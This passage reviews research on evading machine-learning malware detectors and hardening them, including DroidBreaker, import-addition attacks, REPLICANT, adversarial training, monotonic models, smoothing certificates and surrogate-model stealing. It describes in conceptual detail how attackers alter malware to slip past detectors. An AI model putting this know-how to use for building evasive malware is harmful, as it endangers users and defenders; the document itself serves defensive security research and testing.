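In June 2026 Scano and colleagues published DroidBreaker, which produces complete Android apps. It can add features, such as permissions, web addresses and function calls, or hide features the malware already has. Before searching, it discards every change that prevents the app from being rebuilt, and then every change with little influence on the detector. In one test this cut the average number of candidates from 14,418 to 3,080, and the attack worked far better than without the second step.

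Scano and colleagues attacked four detectors. Drebin and Sec-SVM, a variant of Drebin with more even weights, are linear. APIGraph uses similarities between Android functions to recognise malware that has evolved. MaMaDroid models how calls follow one another. They trained the detectors on older apps and tested them on newer ones from two collections, one with test apps from 2018 and the other from 2020 to 2022. For each combination of collection and attack setting, they randomly chose 100 malicious apps that the detectors caught, leaving out packed apps. MaMaDroid caught only 36% of malware in the newer collection without an attack, so they dropped it there.

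The white-box tests covered only the two linear detectors, Drebin and Sec-SVM, and DroidBreaker evaded both every time. It changed on average one feature for Drebin and 6.2 for Sec-SVM, the same as an idealised attack that edits the feature list directly. The need to build a real app therefore gave the detectors almost no extra protection against this attack.

The black-box attacker saw the score and had 40 queries. Scano and colleagues compared DroidBreaker with AdvDroidZero, a black-box attack from 2023. The columns headed "working" multiply each success rate by the share of apps that passed the functionality tests:

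| Detector and test apps | DroidBreaker | DroidBreaker, working | AdvDroidZero | AdvDroidZero, working |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drebin, 2018 | 94% | 86% | 84% | 48% |
| Sec-SVM, 2018 | 96% | 88% | 89% | 51% |
| APIGraph, 2018 | 95% | 87% | 70% | 40% |
| MaMaDroid, 2018 | 100% | 92% | 93% | 53% |
| Drebin, 2020–2022 | 96% | 88% | 31% | 18% |
| Sec-SVM, 2020–2022 | 95% | 87% | 33% | 19% |
| APIGraph, 2020–2022 | 85% | 78% | 30% | 17% |

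DroidBreaker reached nearly all of its reported success rates within ten queries. The exception was APIGraph on the newer apps, where success rose from 66% after ten queries to 85% after 40.

A detector's apparent robustness can depend heavily on the attack used to test it. On the newer apps, Drebin resists about 70% of AdvDroidZero's attacks but only 4% of DroidBreaker's, with the same number of queries. The comparison doesn't show why DroidBreaker does better, because it differs from AdvDroidZero both in how it searches and in what it is allowed to change. McFadden and colleagues want testers to keep those two factors separate.

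An attacker who doesn't know the model still has to alter more of each app. In the black-box tests, DroidBreaker altered more than 300 components per app, such as permissions and calls, compared with 8.6 in the white-box tests. AdvDroidZero altered several thousand. A defender looking for clumsy additions would therefore find many more in the black-box cases, even though DroidBreaker's apps grew by less than 1%.

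### Apps that install but don't work

Scano and colleagues ran three increasingly strict tests, checking whether each altered app could be rebuilt and installed, whether it ran without a fatal error in the phone's logs, and whether it still made the same monitored function calls as the original. They ran the last two tests on a real phone, because some malware behaves differently on an emulator, and used an automatic tool to work through each app's screens for four minutes. They also tested three earlier attacks: AdvDroidZero, ADE (2020) and the 2019 attack by Pierazzi and colleagues.

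| Attack | Installed | No fatal error | Same calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| DroidBreaker, white-box | 100 of 100 | 50 of 50 | 46 of 50 |
| DroidBreaker, black-box | 100 of 100 | 50 of 50 | 46 of 50 |
| Pierazzi and colleagues, original code | 4 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| The same, after one repair | 100 of 100 | 0 of 50 | 0 of 50 |
| The same, after two repairs | 100 of 100 | 50 of 50 | 32 of 50 |
| ADE | 100 of 100 | 20 of 50 | 8 of 50 |
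| AdvDroidZero | 66 of 100 | 42 of 50 | 28 of 50 |

After the first repair to the code of Pierazzi and colleagues, all 100 apps installed, and not one of the 50 that Scano and colleagues ran worked. A study that only checked installation would have reported a functional rate of 100%. Even a check for crashes is too lenient: after the second repair every app ran, but at least 12 of 50 no longer made all the calls that the original made. (The table gives 32 successes, while the text of the paper gives 38.)

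This evidence is stronger against ADE, because Scano and colleagues tested apps that ADE's developers had released, than against Pierazzi and colleagues. Pierazzi and colleagues had reported apps that installed and started, and their tool had modified most of its targets, whereas Scano and colleagues could build only four apps with the original code. Scano and colleagues also say that the code was very sensitive to the versions of the Android tools used with it. Some of the failures may therefore reflect the age of the software and might not have occurred in the original experiment.

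For AdvDroidZero, the corrected figures in the earlier table may still be too high. Only 66 of its 100 apps passed the installation test, but 42 of the 50 apps in the next test ran without a fatal error. That would be very unlikely if the 50 were drawn at random from all 100, so they probably came from the 66 that installed. In that case, the share of all altered apps that worked would be 0.66 × 0.56, or 37%. If the raw 84% success rate against Drebin on the 2018 apps includes apps that failed to install, the corrected rate could be as low as 31% instead of 48%.

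DroidBreaker's own rate of 92% comes from 50 apps per setting, which gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 81% to 97%. Scano and colleagues attribute the four failures to their tools. Two apps broke when the researchers unpacked and rebuilt them without changes. These should still count as failures in practice, because an attacker with the same tools would have the same problem. The monitoring software couldn't record a complete trace for the other two, which may still work.

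The call comparison can be wrong in both directions. Malware that waits for instructions from a server may do nothing harmful in four minutes, so a broken copy could pass. An intact app could fail because it made different calls the second time by chance. Running unaltered apps twice would show how often that happens.

Scano and colleagues set stricter requirements than their predecessors for an altered app's behaviour, but they drop the requirements that it look plausible to an analyst and survive preprocessing. They argue that no machine-learning detector of Android malware yet removes unreachable code, which is difficult to do reliably. The success rates may not hold for a product that does remove it.

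### Added imports in Windows programs

A Windows program lists the operating-system functions it imports, and detectors use this list as evidence of what the program does. In a study published in May 2026, Dautartas and colleagues asked how many extra imports it would take to make malware look benign. They also tried to make it look like a particular category of benign software: office, development, multimedia, security or administration. Malware that passes for a security tool might be trusted more, though they acknowledge that nobody has verified this yet.

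The dataset contained 3,799 files, 678 of them malicious, and recorded which of 2,713 imports each file had. The detector combined four classifiers and chose the most probable of six categories, five benign and one for malware. It caught 87.5% of malware before the attack.

The attacker's generator is a learned policy. A second model picks the benign category that a malicious file already most resembles, and the generator then ranks the imports that the file lacks. Its training objective has four terms, which reward resemblance to real programs in the target category, a regular internal representation, few additions, and success against a stand-in for the detector. The attacker adds the top-ranked imports and never removes any. Dautartas and colleagues compared this with adding the target category's most common imports and with adding imports at random. The figures show the share of malware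 that the detector still caught, averaged over 20 runs:

| Imports added | Chosen by the generator | Most common in the category | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 75% | 84% | 87% |
| 20 | 30% | 69% | 87% |
| 50 | 5% | 50% | 85% |

Adding random imports has hardly any effect, as with the random bytes appended for MalConv. In the toy detector, too, adding a feature with a weight of zero any number of times has no effect. With 20 imports added, 99% of the malware that evaded detection was classified in the intended category.

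The remaining 30% is an average across runs, with a standard deviation of 18 percentage points, so the attack worked much better in some runs than in others. The 70% that evaded detection also includes malware that the detector already missed. Excluding that malware, as Scano and colleagues do, gives a success rate of about 66%, assuming the additions didn't cause the detector to detect any malware it had previously missed.

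Dautartas and colleagues describe their attacker as knowing the features and having representative training data but not the detector's parameters. In practice, the attacker also had the detector's full list of probabilities for each of about 2,660 training files, which were used to train the stand-in. An outsider who saw only verdicts, or who had only 40 queries, might do considerably worse, but they leave testing this to future work. They also split their files at random, so the results are little evidence about malware that appears after training.

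The biggest difference from DroidBreaker is that the success rates in the imports table come from edited feature lists, while DroidBreaker's come from rebuilt apps. Dautartas and colleagues did modify ten real files, adding 50 imports to each, and designed the changes so that every original call would still reach its function. They report no test of whether the files still behaved as before. The design may well be sound, but Pierazzi and colleagues also designed their changes to preserve behaviour, and none of their apps ran on the later phone until Scano and colleagues had repaired the code twice. The Windows study is good evidence that a detector that relies on imports is fragile, but it gives much less evidence about how often an attacker would end up with working malware.

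### What the results mean for layered products

Three of these studies also tested their attacks on commercial antivirus engines. Demetrio and colleagues found that their altered files evaded more than 12 engines on average, though the attack was not designed for any of them. Dautartas and colleagues submitted their ten Windows files to VirusTotal and found that altering them reduced the average number of engines that flagged a file from 48.7 to 22.3, out of about 71. Scano and colleagues used ten VirusTotal queries per app to minimise the number of detections, and the share of engines that flagged an app fell from 27% to 13%.

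Scano and colleagues included a control that the Windows study lacks. They re-signed the original apps with a new certificate, which changes each file's fingerprint but not its code. This alone lowered the share from 27% to 22%, more than a third of the total drop, probably because some engines recognise known files by their fingerprints. The Windows files also had new fingerprints and a new structure, so part of their drop may not be due to the choice of imports. Testing a copy rebuilt in the same way without the extra imports would have shown how much.

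An average over engines is also a poor guide to any one product. A fall from 27% to 13% could mean that every engine misses somewhat more, or that some miss nearly everything and others haven't changed. A customer usually relies on one product and needs to know what share of altered files it misses. Even the most successful of the ten Windows files was flagged by 12 engines.

A complete product on a customer's machine may also watch what a program does once it starts, so its verdict can differ from VirusTotal's. Suppose the toy detector is the static layer of a product like the one Ponte and colleagues describe. The product blocks files that score above 2.0, passes those below −1.0 and runs the rest in a sandbox. The original malware scores 3.0 and is blocked. Addition A alone lowers the score to 1.8, which is enough to avoid the immediate block. Even with all four additions the score is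 −0.3, so the file still goes to the sandbox, and none of the additions changes what the malware does there. Under the static layer's usual threshold of zero, a score of −0.3 would have counted as a successful evasion.

Static evasion can still do harm despite the later layers. In this arrangement, a file that scores below −1.0 never reaches the sandbox, so an attacker who lowers the score far enough avoids the check that the changes could not have fooled. White-box attacks on linear detectors can often push the score past this threshold, because the attacker can keep adding benign features. A developer can limit the damage by sending some low-scoring files to the sandbox, though this requires more computing.

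To find out how a layered product performs, a tester has to submit altered malware that still works to the whole product and record which layer, if any, stops each file. As a control, the tester should do the same with copies that were rebuilt but not otherwise altered. The tester should also repeat the test some days later, because VirusTotal passes submitted files to antivirus companies, and an engine that misses a file on the first day may have a signature for it by the second week.

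## Making a detector harder to evade

Developers can retrain a detector on altered malware that evaded it, or build a model that gives less weight to benign features. Retraining works with almost any existing detector, but it may not protect against attacks missing from the training data. Some restricted models come with a proof that certain changes can never help the attacker, but they usually detect less ordinary malware.

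### Training on altered malware

In adversarial training, the developer adds altered samples with correct labels to the training set, choosing ones that make the current model fail. McFadden and colleagues give the usual formula. If θ stands for the model's parameters (in a linear detector, its weights), the developer looks for

min_θ mean_{(x, y) in D} [ max_{x′ in Δ(x)} L(f_θ(x′), y) ].

It is easiest to read from the inside out:

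- L is the loss, which measures how wrong the model's answer f_θ(x′) is when the correct label is y. For malware, the loss is high when the score is low.
- Δ(x) is the set of altered versions of the sample x that the attacker can produce. For malware, it should contain only programs that still work.
- The maximum selects the altered version with the highest loss, which is the attacker's best attempt.
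- The mean runs over all samples x and labels y in the training data D.
- The minimum is the developer's part, which is to adjust θ until the average of these worst cases is as low as possible.

The toy detector from the previous section gave its malware a score of 3.0, which fell to −0.3 after additions A to D. The version with all four additions gives the maximum here. The developer labels that version malicious, adds it to the training set and fits the model again. Since A to D now occur in both malware and benign programs, they are weaker evidence of harmlessness, and their weights move towards zero. The developer then attacks the new model and repeats the process.

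With a real detector, there are too many combinations of changes to check, so the developer has to settle for the best version that an attack finds. If the attack is poor, the training minimises an underestimate of the worst case. In *Arms Race in Adversarial Malware Detection*, Li, Li and colleagues (2021) concluded from earlier studies that adversarial training is only as good as the defender's ability to identify the most powerful attack (the maximum in the formula), and that effective defences often require the defender to know which changes the attacker can make (Δ).

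### REPLICANT as attacker and as training partner

REPLICANT, which McFadden and colleagues published in August 2026, attacks Android malware detectors with a learned policy. At each step, the policy either adds a fragment of code from a benign app or submits the app to the target. It loses a point for each addition or failed submission and gains a large reward for evasion. It trains on a surrogate detector before attacking the real target, which returns only a label.

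McFadden and colleagues tested REPLICANT on 1,764 pairings of surrogate and target, using seven detectors, three feature spaces and training data from two different years. On average, 78.8% of the malware evaded the target within 20 queries. With the same permitted changes, the rate was 65.2% for the best of the earlier Android attacks and about 73% for the best of five learned attacks that the team adapted from Windows. Choosing fragments and submission times at random still gave a rate of 59.4%, so most of REPLICANT's success does not require a learned strategy.

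McFadden and colleagues obtained these rates using code fragments whose effect on the features they had calculated in advance. They assume the malware still behaves the same way because the fragments only add code. Scano and colleagues found that many apps with transplanted code did not work properly, so the share of apps that evade detection and still work could be lower.

To harden a detector, McFadden and colleagues ran 15 rounds of training. In each round they trained a new white-box version of REPLICANT against the current detector, collected every evasive sample it found along the way, and retrained the detector on them. For comparison, they did the same with the 2019 attack by Pierazzi and colleagues, known as APG, which always adds the fragment that lowers the score most. They used only Drebin's features for this experiment. The figures are white-box success rates after the last round:

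| Detector | Trained on REPLICANT, attacked by REPLICANT | Trained on REPLICANT, attacked by APG | Trained on APG, attacked by APG | Trained on APG, attacked by REPLICANT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear SVM, as in Drebin | 9.8% | 10.1% | 100.0% | 99.9% |
| Sec-SVM | 8.9% | 9.3% | 49.3% | 48.4% |
| Random forest | 1.9% | 3.7% | 7.8% | 77.4% |
| DeepDrebin | 7.2% | 17.2% | 13.6% | 12.1% |
| RAMDA (neural network) | 16.0% | 14.0% | 19.6% | 86.9% |
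| HCC (neural network) | 18.2% | 51.2% | 46.6% | 25.7% |
| DRMD (reinforcement learning) | 7.6% | 8.8% | 12.2% | 86.4% |
| Mean | 9.9% | 16.3% | 35.6% | 62.4% |

Training a detector against a weaker attack can make it look more robust than it is. After the random forest was trained on APG, APG succeeded only 7.8% of the time, but REPLICANT still succeeded 77.4% of the time. McFadden and colleagues explain that APG is greedy and deterministic, so each round of training covers only a few of the possible fragments. REPLICANT tries many combinations while it learns, and the detector trains on all the successful ones.

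Training on REPLICANT brought the mean success rate of both attacks below 17%, but HCC remained easy to evade with APG.

Attacker and defender had the same set of fragments in that experiment. McFadden and colleagues also trained detectors on half of the fragments and gradually gave the attacker the rest. REPLICANT's success rate rose from 8.7% to 91.3%. The attacker was using the same technique with more code from benign apps, which any attacker can collect. The result suggests that the detectors had learned to discount particular fragments without becoming much better at recognising disguised malicious behaviour.

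Hardening also affects detection when there is no attack. In the first month after training, it lowered mean F1 from 0.80 to 0.75. Sec-SVM fell from 0.79 to 0.61, while DeepDrebin lost nothing. Averaged over three years, F1 was slightly higher with hardening (0.30 instead of 0.27), perhaps because the altered samples resemble some later malware. Both three-year averages are very low, so the detectors need regular retraining, which can weaken the protection again unless it includes new altered samples.

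The evidence on adversarial training for Windows detectors is mixed. In *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design*, Gimenez, Sivaprasad and Fritz (2025) ran eight black-box attacks on 200 malicious files that each detector had caught. Boosted trees using EMBER's features resisted all eight attacks on 75% of the files. After adversarial training with 1,033 altered samples, the tree models resisted all eight on about 95%, with no loss of ordinary accuracy. However, each attack had only 60 seconds per file, and the training samples apparently came from the same software package as the test attacks. *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?* (2026) reports much worse results for detectors that adapt to new malware each month. For these detectors, adversarial training was essential against changes to the feature values, but against changes to actual program files it helped only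 marginally and severely reduced ordinary detection.

### Limits on benign weights

The toy detector's weakness is that four benign features can outweigh three malicious ones. If the developer doesn't let any benign weight go below −0.3, adding all four features lowers the score by at most 1.2, from 3.0 to no lower than 1.8, and the file still counts as malicious.

The cap guarantees that k additions can lower the score by at most 0.3 × k. Ten suitable additions would still bring the score to zero, so the cap only protects against an attacker who can't make that many.

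Sec-SVM applies the same idea to Drebin, and an attacker can evade it too with enough changes. In *More Is Never Less*, Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro (2026) let a white-box attacker add up to 100 code fragments, and all the malware that Sec-SVM had caught then evaded it.

The cap can also cause false alarms. In the original detector, a legitimate program with the suspicious feature of weight 2.0 and the benign feature A scores −1.5 + 2.0 − 1.2 = −0.7 and passes. With the cap, it scores −1.5 + 2.0 − 0.3 = 0.2, and the detector flags it. The developer could raise the threshold to 0.5, but the detector would then miss any malware whose only suspicious feature is that one.

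### Monotonic models

The developer can also allow no negative weights (the bias of −1.5 may stay, because it is the same for every file). Additions A to D then have no effect, and the malware's score stays at 3.0 however many benign features the attacker adds. A model like this, whose score can never fall when features are added, is called monotonic. *Non-Negative Networks Against Adversarial Attacks* (2018) explains that such a model learns to ignore benign features, because training pushes their weights towards zero. *Defending Malware Classification Networks Against Adversarial Perturbations with Non-Negative Weight Restrictions* (Kouzemtchenko, 2018) starts with a fully monotonic network and then tries looser constraints to recover accuracy. If the model is no longer monotonic, it loses the proof that adding features cannot lower its score.

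Gimenez and colleagues prove that a detector resists all permitted changes if two conditions hold. Let P be a program and P′ a version that the attacker can make from it. The extractor φ must be monotonic, so that no feature is lower in P′ than in P, and so must the model f:

φ(P) ≤ φ(P′), and if x ≤ x′, then f(x) ≤ f(x′).

Together these give f(φ(P)) ≤ f(φ(P′)), so malware that scores above the threshold stays above it, however large the change. Conversely, any detector that resists all permitted changes can provably be rewritten as a monotonic model on suitably processed features.

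EMBER's features do not meet the condition on the extractor, because they include the share of each byte value in the file, which an attacker can lower just by adding content. If 100 of 1,000 bytes have a certain value, the share is 10%, and it falls to 5% when the attacker adds 1,000 bytes with other values. On EMBER's features, a monotonic network resisted all eight attacks for only 71.5% of the files, compared with 82.0% for an ordinary network, and was also less accurate.

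Gimenez and colleagues then chose 40 features that an attacker can hardly reduce. On these, the monotonic network resisted every attack, but its ordinary performance fell sharply. It scored a random malicious file higher than a random benign one only 69% of the time (guessing would give 50%). An ordinary network using the same 40 features did so 90% of the time and also resisted every attack they tried, but there was no proof that it would resist others.

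Their compromise, ERDALT, learns from examples of attacks how to combine features into values that the attacker can't lower. For example, if an attacker replaces one function call with an equivalent one, the count for the original function falls, but the sum of the two counts stays the same. ERDALT resisted all the attacks for 96% of files and ranked malware above benign files 93% of the time. Its proof covers only the kinds of change in its training examples.

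Herzog and colleagues reduced this drawback for Android with a detector called MalSets. A text encoder turns each of an app's Drebin features into a list of numbers, and a small network converts that list into 200 values. MalSets keeps only the highest value at each of the 200 positions across the app's features. The score is a weighted sum of these maxima, with no negative weights. Adding a feature can't lower any maximum, so it can't lower the score.

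MalConv also keeps only maximum responses, but that doesn't prevent evasion by itself. When Herzog and colleagues allowed negative weights in the last step, a white-box attack succeeded 96.5% of the time by raising values that counted as benign. Constraining only the last step also fails if earlier steps can cancel evidence. In DeepDrebin, constraining only that step reduced F1 from 0.38 to 0.18, and the white-box attack still always succeeded.

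They trained each detector on apps from 2021, updated it every month with 400 new labels, and tested it on apps from July 2022 to December 2024. None of five attacks ever evaded a fully monotonic model. The table shows what this cost in F1 on unaltered apps:

| Detector | Ordinary F1 | Monotonic F1 | Share of F1 lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drebin | 0.31 | 0.24 | 23% |
| Boosted trees | 0.38 | 0.24 | 37% |
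| DeepDrebin | 0.38 | 0.13 | 65% |
| MalSets | 0.48 | 0.38 | 20% |

Even after the loss, MalSets scores about as well as ordinary boosted trees. One reason is that it uses every text string the extractor finds, while the other detectors use a fixed list of 10,000. If a benign app contains all the features of a malicious one, a monotonic detector must give the benign app at least as high a score, so it can't flag the malware without also flagging the benign app. According to Herzog and colleagues, this problem affects 32% of malware with the fixed list and 3% with all strings.

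The proof covers only additions, so it does not apply to an attacker who can hide malicious features, as DroidBreaker does. In the toy detector without negative weights, hiding the features worth 2.0 and 1.5 would lower the score to −0.5. Herzog and colleagues also point out that a monotonic model does not defend against poisoning.

### Ensembles

An ensemble combines the verdicts of several models. How much it helps depends on whether the models make different mistakes. Suppose three detectors each miss 30% of altered files, and the product blocks a file if any of them flags it. If the misses are independent, 0.3³ = 2.7% of the altered files get through, but if the same additions fool all three detectors, 30% still get through. This blocking rule can also raise the false positive rate, from 0.1% for each detector to as much as 0.3% for the product.

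Classifiers in an ensemble tend to fail together when they use the same features. Random forests and boosted trees are ensembles of decision trees, and Herzog and colleagues' white-box attack evaded both every time. It was just as successful against a forest designed to withstand small changes. Dautartas and colleagues attacked a Windows detector that combined four classifiers, all of which used the same list of imports.

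### Certificates for small changes

A robustness certificate gives the amount by which an attacker could alter a given file without changing the detector's verdict. Developers often obtain one through randomized smoothing, in which the detector classifies many randomly damaged copies of the file and takes a majority vote.

Suppose a detector divides its features into 100 groups, and each copy keeps ten groups at random and blanks the rest. An attacker who alters one group affects only the 10% of copies that kept it. If the detector classifies 75% of all possible copies as malicious, at least 65% are still classified that way after one group is altered, and at least 55% after two. Altering three groups could eliminate the majority, so the certificate covers two. The argument holds for any model and any change within those groups.

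*Towards Certified Malware Detection* (Giri, Nicolazzo and colleagues, 2026) applies smoothing to EMBER's features, in groups of about 50. The method classifies 50 copies of each file, each with 20% of the groups blanked and random noise added to some of the remaining features. The paper reports that the smoothed model resists automatically rewritten programs better than an unprotected one. But since each copy keeps 80% of the groups, one altered group appears in 80% of the copies and could in the worst case change all their votes. The counting argument above gives no guarantee at that setting, so a certificate would need further assumptions about the model. The vote is also imprecise with only 50 copies. Even if all 50 are classified as malicious, the 95% confidence interval for the share of all possible copies that would be classified that way extends down to about 93%.

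Certificates often cover much smaller changes than attackers make. *RS-Del* (2023) certifies files against inserted, deleted and replaced bytes by deleting bytes at random. According to *Certified Adversarial Robustness of Machine Learning-based Malware Detectors via (De)Randomized Smoothing* (2024), it gives the correct verdict for 91% of files and certifies that changing up to 128 bytes won't alter that verdict. Kolosnjaji and colleagues added 10,000 bytes in their attack on MalConv. Because attackers can add content freely to Windows malware, such a certificate rules out very few of the changes they could make.

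Smoothing also slows detection, because the detector has to classify every file dozens of times or more. It can reduce accuracy on unaltered files too, which Gimenez and colleagues describe as a significant drawback of an earlier smoothed detector.

### A Windows detector with three layers

Detection layers that examine different evidence should be harder to fool at the same time than models that share features. In September 2026, Ponte and colleagues tested this with OBELISK, a Windows detector that combines 236 signatures, boosted trees that use EMBER's features, and a neural network that analyses reports of a program's behaviour in an emulator.

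They compared 37 configurations. In the standard one, the emulator receives every file that the signatures leave undecided and the trees don't flag. The other 36 use two thresholds to send it only the files that the trees can't classify confidently. Some of these also train the later layers only on files that earlier layers hadn't already decided.

Emulation takes about eight seconds per file. The standard configuration needed at least four seconds per file on average, roughly ten times as long as most of the others, and took more than 100 hours to train. The fastest configuration to train used 3,373 behaviour reports instead of 67,611 and still caught about 96% of malware at a false positive rate of about 1%. That looks like a very good trade-off when no one is trying to evade the detector.

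The fast configuration performed poorly under attack. Ponte and colleagues altered 700 malicious files by adding benign content or appending bytes, and counted a file as evasive if any of the available attacks succeeded. The standard configuration was the most robust against nearly every type of attacker. In the fast configuration, the trees accepted such a wide range of scores as benign that many altered files never reached the emulator. The behaviour model, trained on so few reports, stopped almost none of those that did. Among the configurations with two thresholds, intermediate settings were the most robust.

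The attacker's knowledge mattered most for the signatures. In the standard configuration, the signatures stopped about 75% of attacks when the attacker didn't know them, and about 25% when the attacker knew them and avoided matching content. Even the 75% may be too high for new malware, because the malware dates from April 2022 and the signatures from April 2025, so analysts had three years to write rules for it.

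Even failed attacks slowed the system, because larger files take longer to analyse and more of them go to the emulator. Ponte and colleagues recommend the standard configuration when robustness matters most and a delay of several seconds per file is acceptable. When verdicts must be fast but there is plenty of time for training, they suggest an intermediate threshold with every layer trained on all the data, which was nearly as robust.

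These results probably overstate how well the system resists evasion. Nobody attacked the behaviour model directly. The attackers prepared their files against the early layers or a surrogate because waiting for the emulator after every query would have taken too long. An attacker with enough time to query the whole system would do at least as well.

### Testing with an attacker who knows the defence

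In an adaptive test, the attacker knows how the defence works and changes the attack accordingly. Testing a defence against attacks that predate it can make it look much stronger than it is. In McFadden and colleagues' tests, fixed white-box policies, apparently trained before the hardening, succeeded against the hardened detectors only 0.1% of the time. New policies trained against the hardened detectors succeeded 9.9% of the time, though over a shorter test period.

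The right adaptation depends on the defence:

| Defence | What the adaptive attacker should try |
|---|---|
| Adversarial training | a new search against the final model, including changes left out of the training |
| Capped weights | many more additions than the original detector required |
| Monotonic model | hiding malicious features, and looking for features that additions can lower |
| Ensemble | lowering the scores of all members at once |
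| Randomized smoothing | lowering the average score over many random copies, with changes larger than the certificate covers |
| Layered product | reaching the score at which the file skips the later layers |

Herzog and colleagues adapted APG to MalSets by using their knowledge of the model's structure to calculate exactly how much each code fragment would change the score. This took about a thousandth of the computation needed by the usual method for neural networks. The attack still failed, as the proof guaranteed. Such a test is worth running even when there is a proof, because it checks that the software matches the mathematics.

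If a detector's robustness has not been proven, a tester can raise the attacker's budget until the attack's success rate stops rising. The tester should turn off query limits and query monitoring while measuring the model itself, since they slow the attacker down without making the model more robust.

Running several attacks, including simple ones, also helps. After HCC was trained on REPLICANT, the greedy APG attack succeeded against it 51.2% of the time, while the more sophisticated REPLICANT succeeded only 18.2% of the time. A tester should therefore count a file as evasive if any attack succeeds on it, as Ponte and colleagues did, instead of reporting the average success rate or only the result of the best-regarded attack.

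## Measuring what outsiders learn by submitting files

An outsider who submits files to a detector may want to copy the whole model, locate its decision boundary, or find one malicious file that passes. These aims require very different numbers of submissions, so a detector that takes many submissions to copy may still let an attacker find an evasive file after relatively few.

To copy the model, the attacker trains a surrogate meant to give the same verdicts as the target on all kinds of files. A competitor who wants to sell the copy only needs it to detect malware well, but a malware author who wants to practise attacks on it also needs it to repeat the target's mistakes.

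A detector's decision boundary separates the files it labels malicious from those it labels benign. An attacker who locates this boundary near one piece of malware knows which changes to that file would alter the verdict, but may know nothing about how the detector treats other files.

Finding one file that evades detection takes the fewest submissions. DroidBreaker usually needed ten or fewer, and REPLICANT, which uses only the detector's labels, usually evaded its targets within 20. Copying a model usually takes thousands of submissions.

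### From answers to a surrogate

Scores can reveal a simple model completely. The toy detector from the earlier sections has seven feature weights and a bias, which makes eight unknown numbers. Suppose an attacker could submit any combination of features and see the exact score. A file with no features would score −1.5, which is the bias. Seven more files, each with a different feature, would reveal the weights. In general, recovering a linear model with d features takes d + 1 queries.

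In *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (2016), Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues used this kind of calculation, and a different method for decision trees, to copy models they had trained on two commercial prediction services. Each copy took between 650 and 4,013 queries and gave the same answer as the original on every input they tested.

A label reveals much less than a score. In the toy detector, a file with only the feature of weight 2.0 scores 0.5, so the detector labels it "malicious". The attacker learns that the weight and the bias add up to more than zero, but a weight of 1.6 or 10 would have produced the same label. When Tramèr and colleagues hid the scores, their copies still matched the targets on more than 99% of possible inputs, but building them took up to 100 times as many queries.

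Malware detectors are harder to copy in this way, because the attacker has to submit real programs and can't switch features on one at a time. Attackers therefore treat the target as a source of labels and train a surrogate on its answers. Rigaki and Garcia (2022), in *Stealing and Evading Malware Classifiers and Antivirus at Low False Positive Conditions*, describe the process:

- The attacker collects a large number of malicious and benign programs and submits a random sample of them.
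- The attacker trains a first surrogate on the target's answers.
- The surrogate scores the files that remain, and the attacker submits those about which it is least certain, because their labels say the most about where the boundary lies.
- The attacker adds the new answers to the training set, trains the surrogate again and repeats the last two steps.

An attacker who chooses which files to submit to a target detector, and trains a surrogate model on the labels it returns, is using active learning. Developers also use this method when labels are hard to obtain. The attacker keeps the target's labels even where they are wrong, because the surrogate should make the same errors.

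An attacker can approximate a detector without knowing which features it uses. Ali and Eshete (2020), in *Best-Effort Adversarial Approximation of Black-Box Malware Classifiers*, converted programs into images and trained an existing image classifier on the target detector's labels. The resulting models matched the labels of a network that reads raw bytes and of EMBER's decision trees on about 90% of files.

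### Agreement and borderline files

The usual measure of a copy is its agreement with the target, also called fidelity. If f is the target, g the surrogate and N the number of test files, then

agreement = (number of test files x for which f(x) = g(x)) / N.

Suppose a test set contains 900 easy files and 100 borderline ones. The surrogate agrees with the target on all the easy files and on 50 of the borderline ones. Its agreement is

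(900 + 50) / 1,000 = 95%.

The figure is 50% on borderline files, no better than chance. An attacker who alters malware step by step moves it towards the decision boundary, so the 50% is much more relevant to evasion than the 95%.

High agreement can also arise without any copying. Two competent detectors agree on most files simply because both are usually right. Ali and Eshete's version of EMBER's model was 97.8% accurate and their surrogate 91%. If both figures refer to the true labels and the two models make errors independently, they should agree on

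0.978 × 0.91 + 0.022 × 0.09 = 0.892, or about 89% of files.

The measured 90% is hardly more than that. It is therefore weak evidence that the surrogate learned anything specific to its target.

In *Attackers Can Do Better*, Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber (2025) trained 180 surrogates for each of three image classifiers. The surrogates reproduced their target's correct answers much better than its incorrect ones. An evasive file is one that the detector gets wrong, so if the result holds for malware, a surrogate's overall agreement with the detector will tend to overstate how useful it is for evasion.

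A simple baseline for the surrogate's agreement with the target is the target's accuracy, meaning its agreement with the true labels. Only agreement above this baseline clearly shows that the surrogate has learned some of the target's errors.

### Copies of classifiers and antivirus products

Rigaki and Garcia's attacker saw only labels. They copied three published classifiers that use EMBER's features: EMBER's 2018 model, and a tree model and a neural network from SOREL-20M, a larger dataset. They also copied four unnamed antivirus products, which were installed on virtual machines without an internet connection and scanned the files without running them.

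They set each product's surrogate to a false positive rate of 1%. For the published classifiers, the rate was between 0.2% and 1%. The last column of the table is the baseline, taken from the accuracy that they report for each target:

| Target | Maximum queries | Agreement of the best surrogate | Agreement of the true labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| EMBER's 2018 model | 25,000 | 97.8% | 96.5% |
| SOREL-20M trees | 25,000 | 99.1% | 98.9% |
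| SOREL-20M network | 25,000 | 98.9% | 98.7% |
| Product A | 4,000 | 97.4% | 98.2% |
| Product B | 4,000 | 99.0% | 99.9% |
| Product C | 4,000 | 98.6% | 99.5% |
| Product D | 4,000 | 96.9% | 96.9% |

The best type of surrogate for the published classifiers needed only about 13,000 queries to reach its peak, while EMBER's developers had trained their model on 600,000 labelled files. But none of the surrogates of the products clearly beat the baseline. The products flagged almost no benign files, so setting the surrogates to flag 1% of them lowered agreement by up to 0.3 percentage points. The best surrogates of the published classifiers did beat the baseline, by at most 1.3 points, but they received each file's true label as an additional input. Malware authors could supply that label, because they know that their own files are malicious, so most of the agreement came from information an attacker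 would already have.

The most successful surrogates for the products had also trained on EMBER's public data, which required no queries. Ordinary networks trained only on the products' outputs reached at most 83% agreement. This again suggests that much of what the better surrogates learned was about malware in general.

The next step is transfer, in which the attacker alters malware until it evades the surrogate and hopes that it also evades the target. Rigaki and Garcia did this with two existing attacks, one of them GAMMA, which adds content from benign programs. They then let the products go online and update themselves, and scanned the files again. The table shows how much malware each product caught, before and after GAMMA had altered it using the surrogate trained with public data:

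| Product | Unaltered, offline | Altered, offline | Unaltered, online | Altered, online |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 89.0% | 56.2% | 88.9% | 58.2% |
| B | 100% | 98.8% | 100% | 97.8% |
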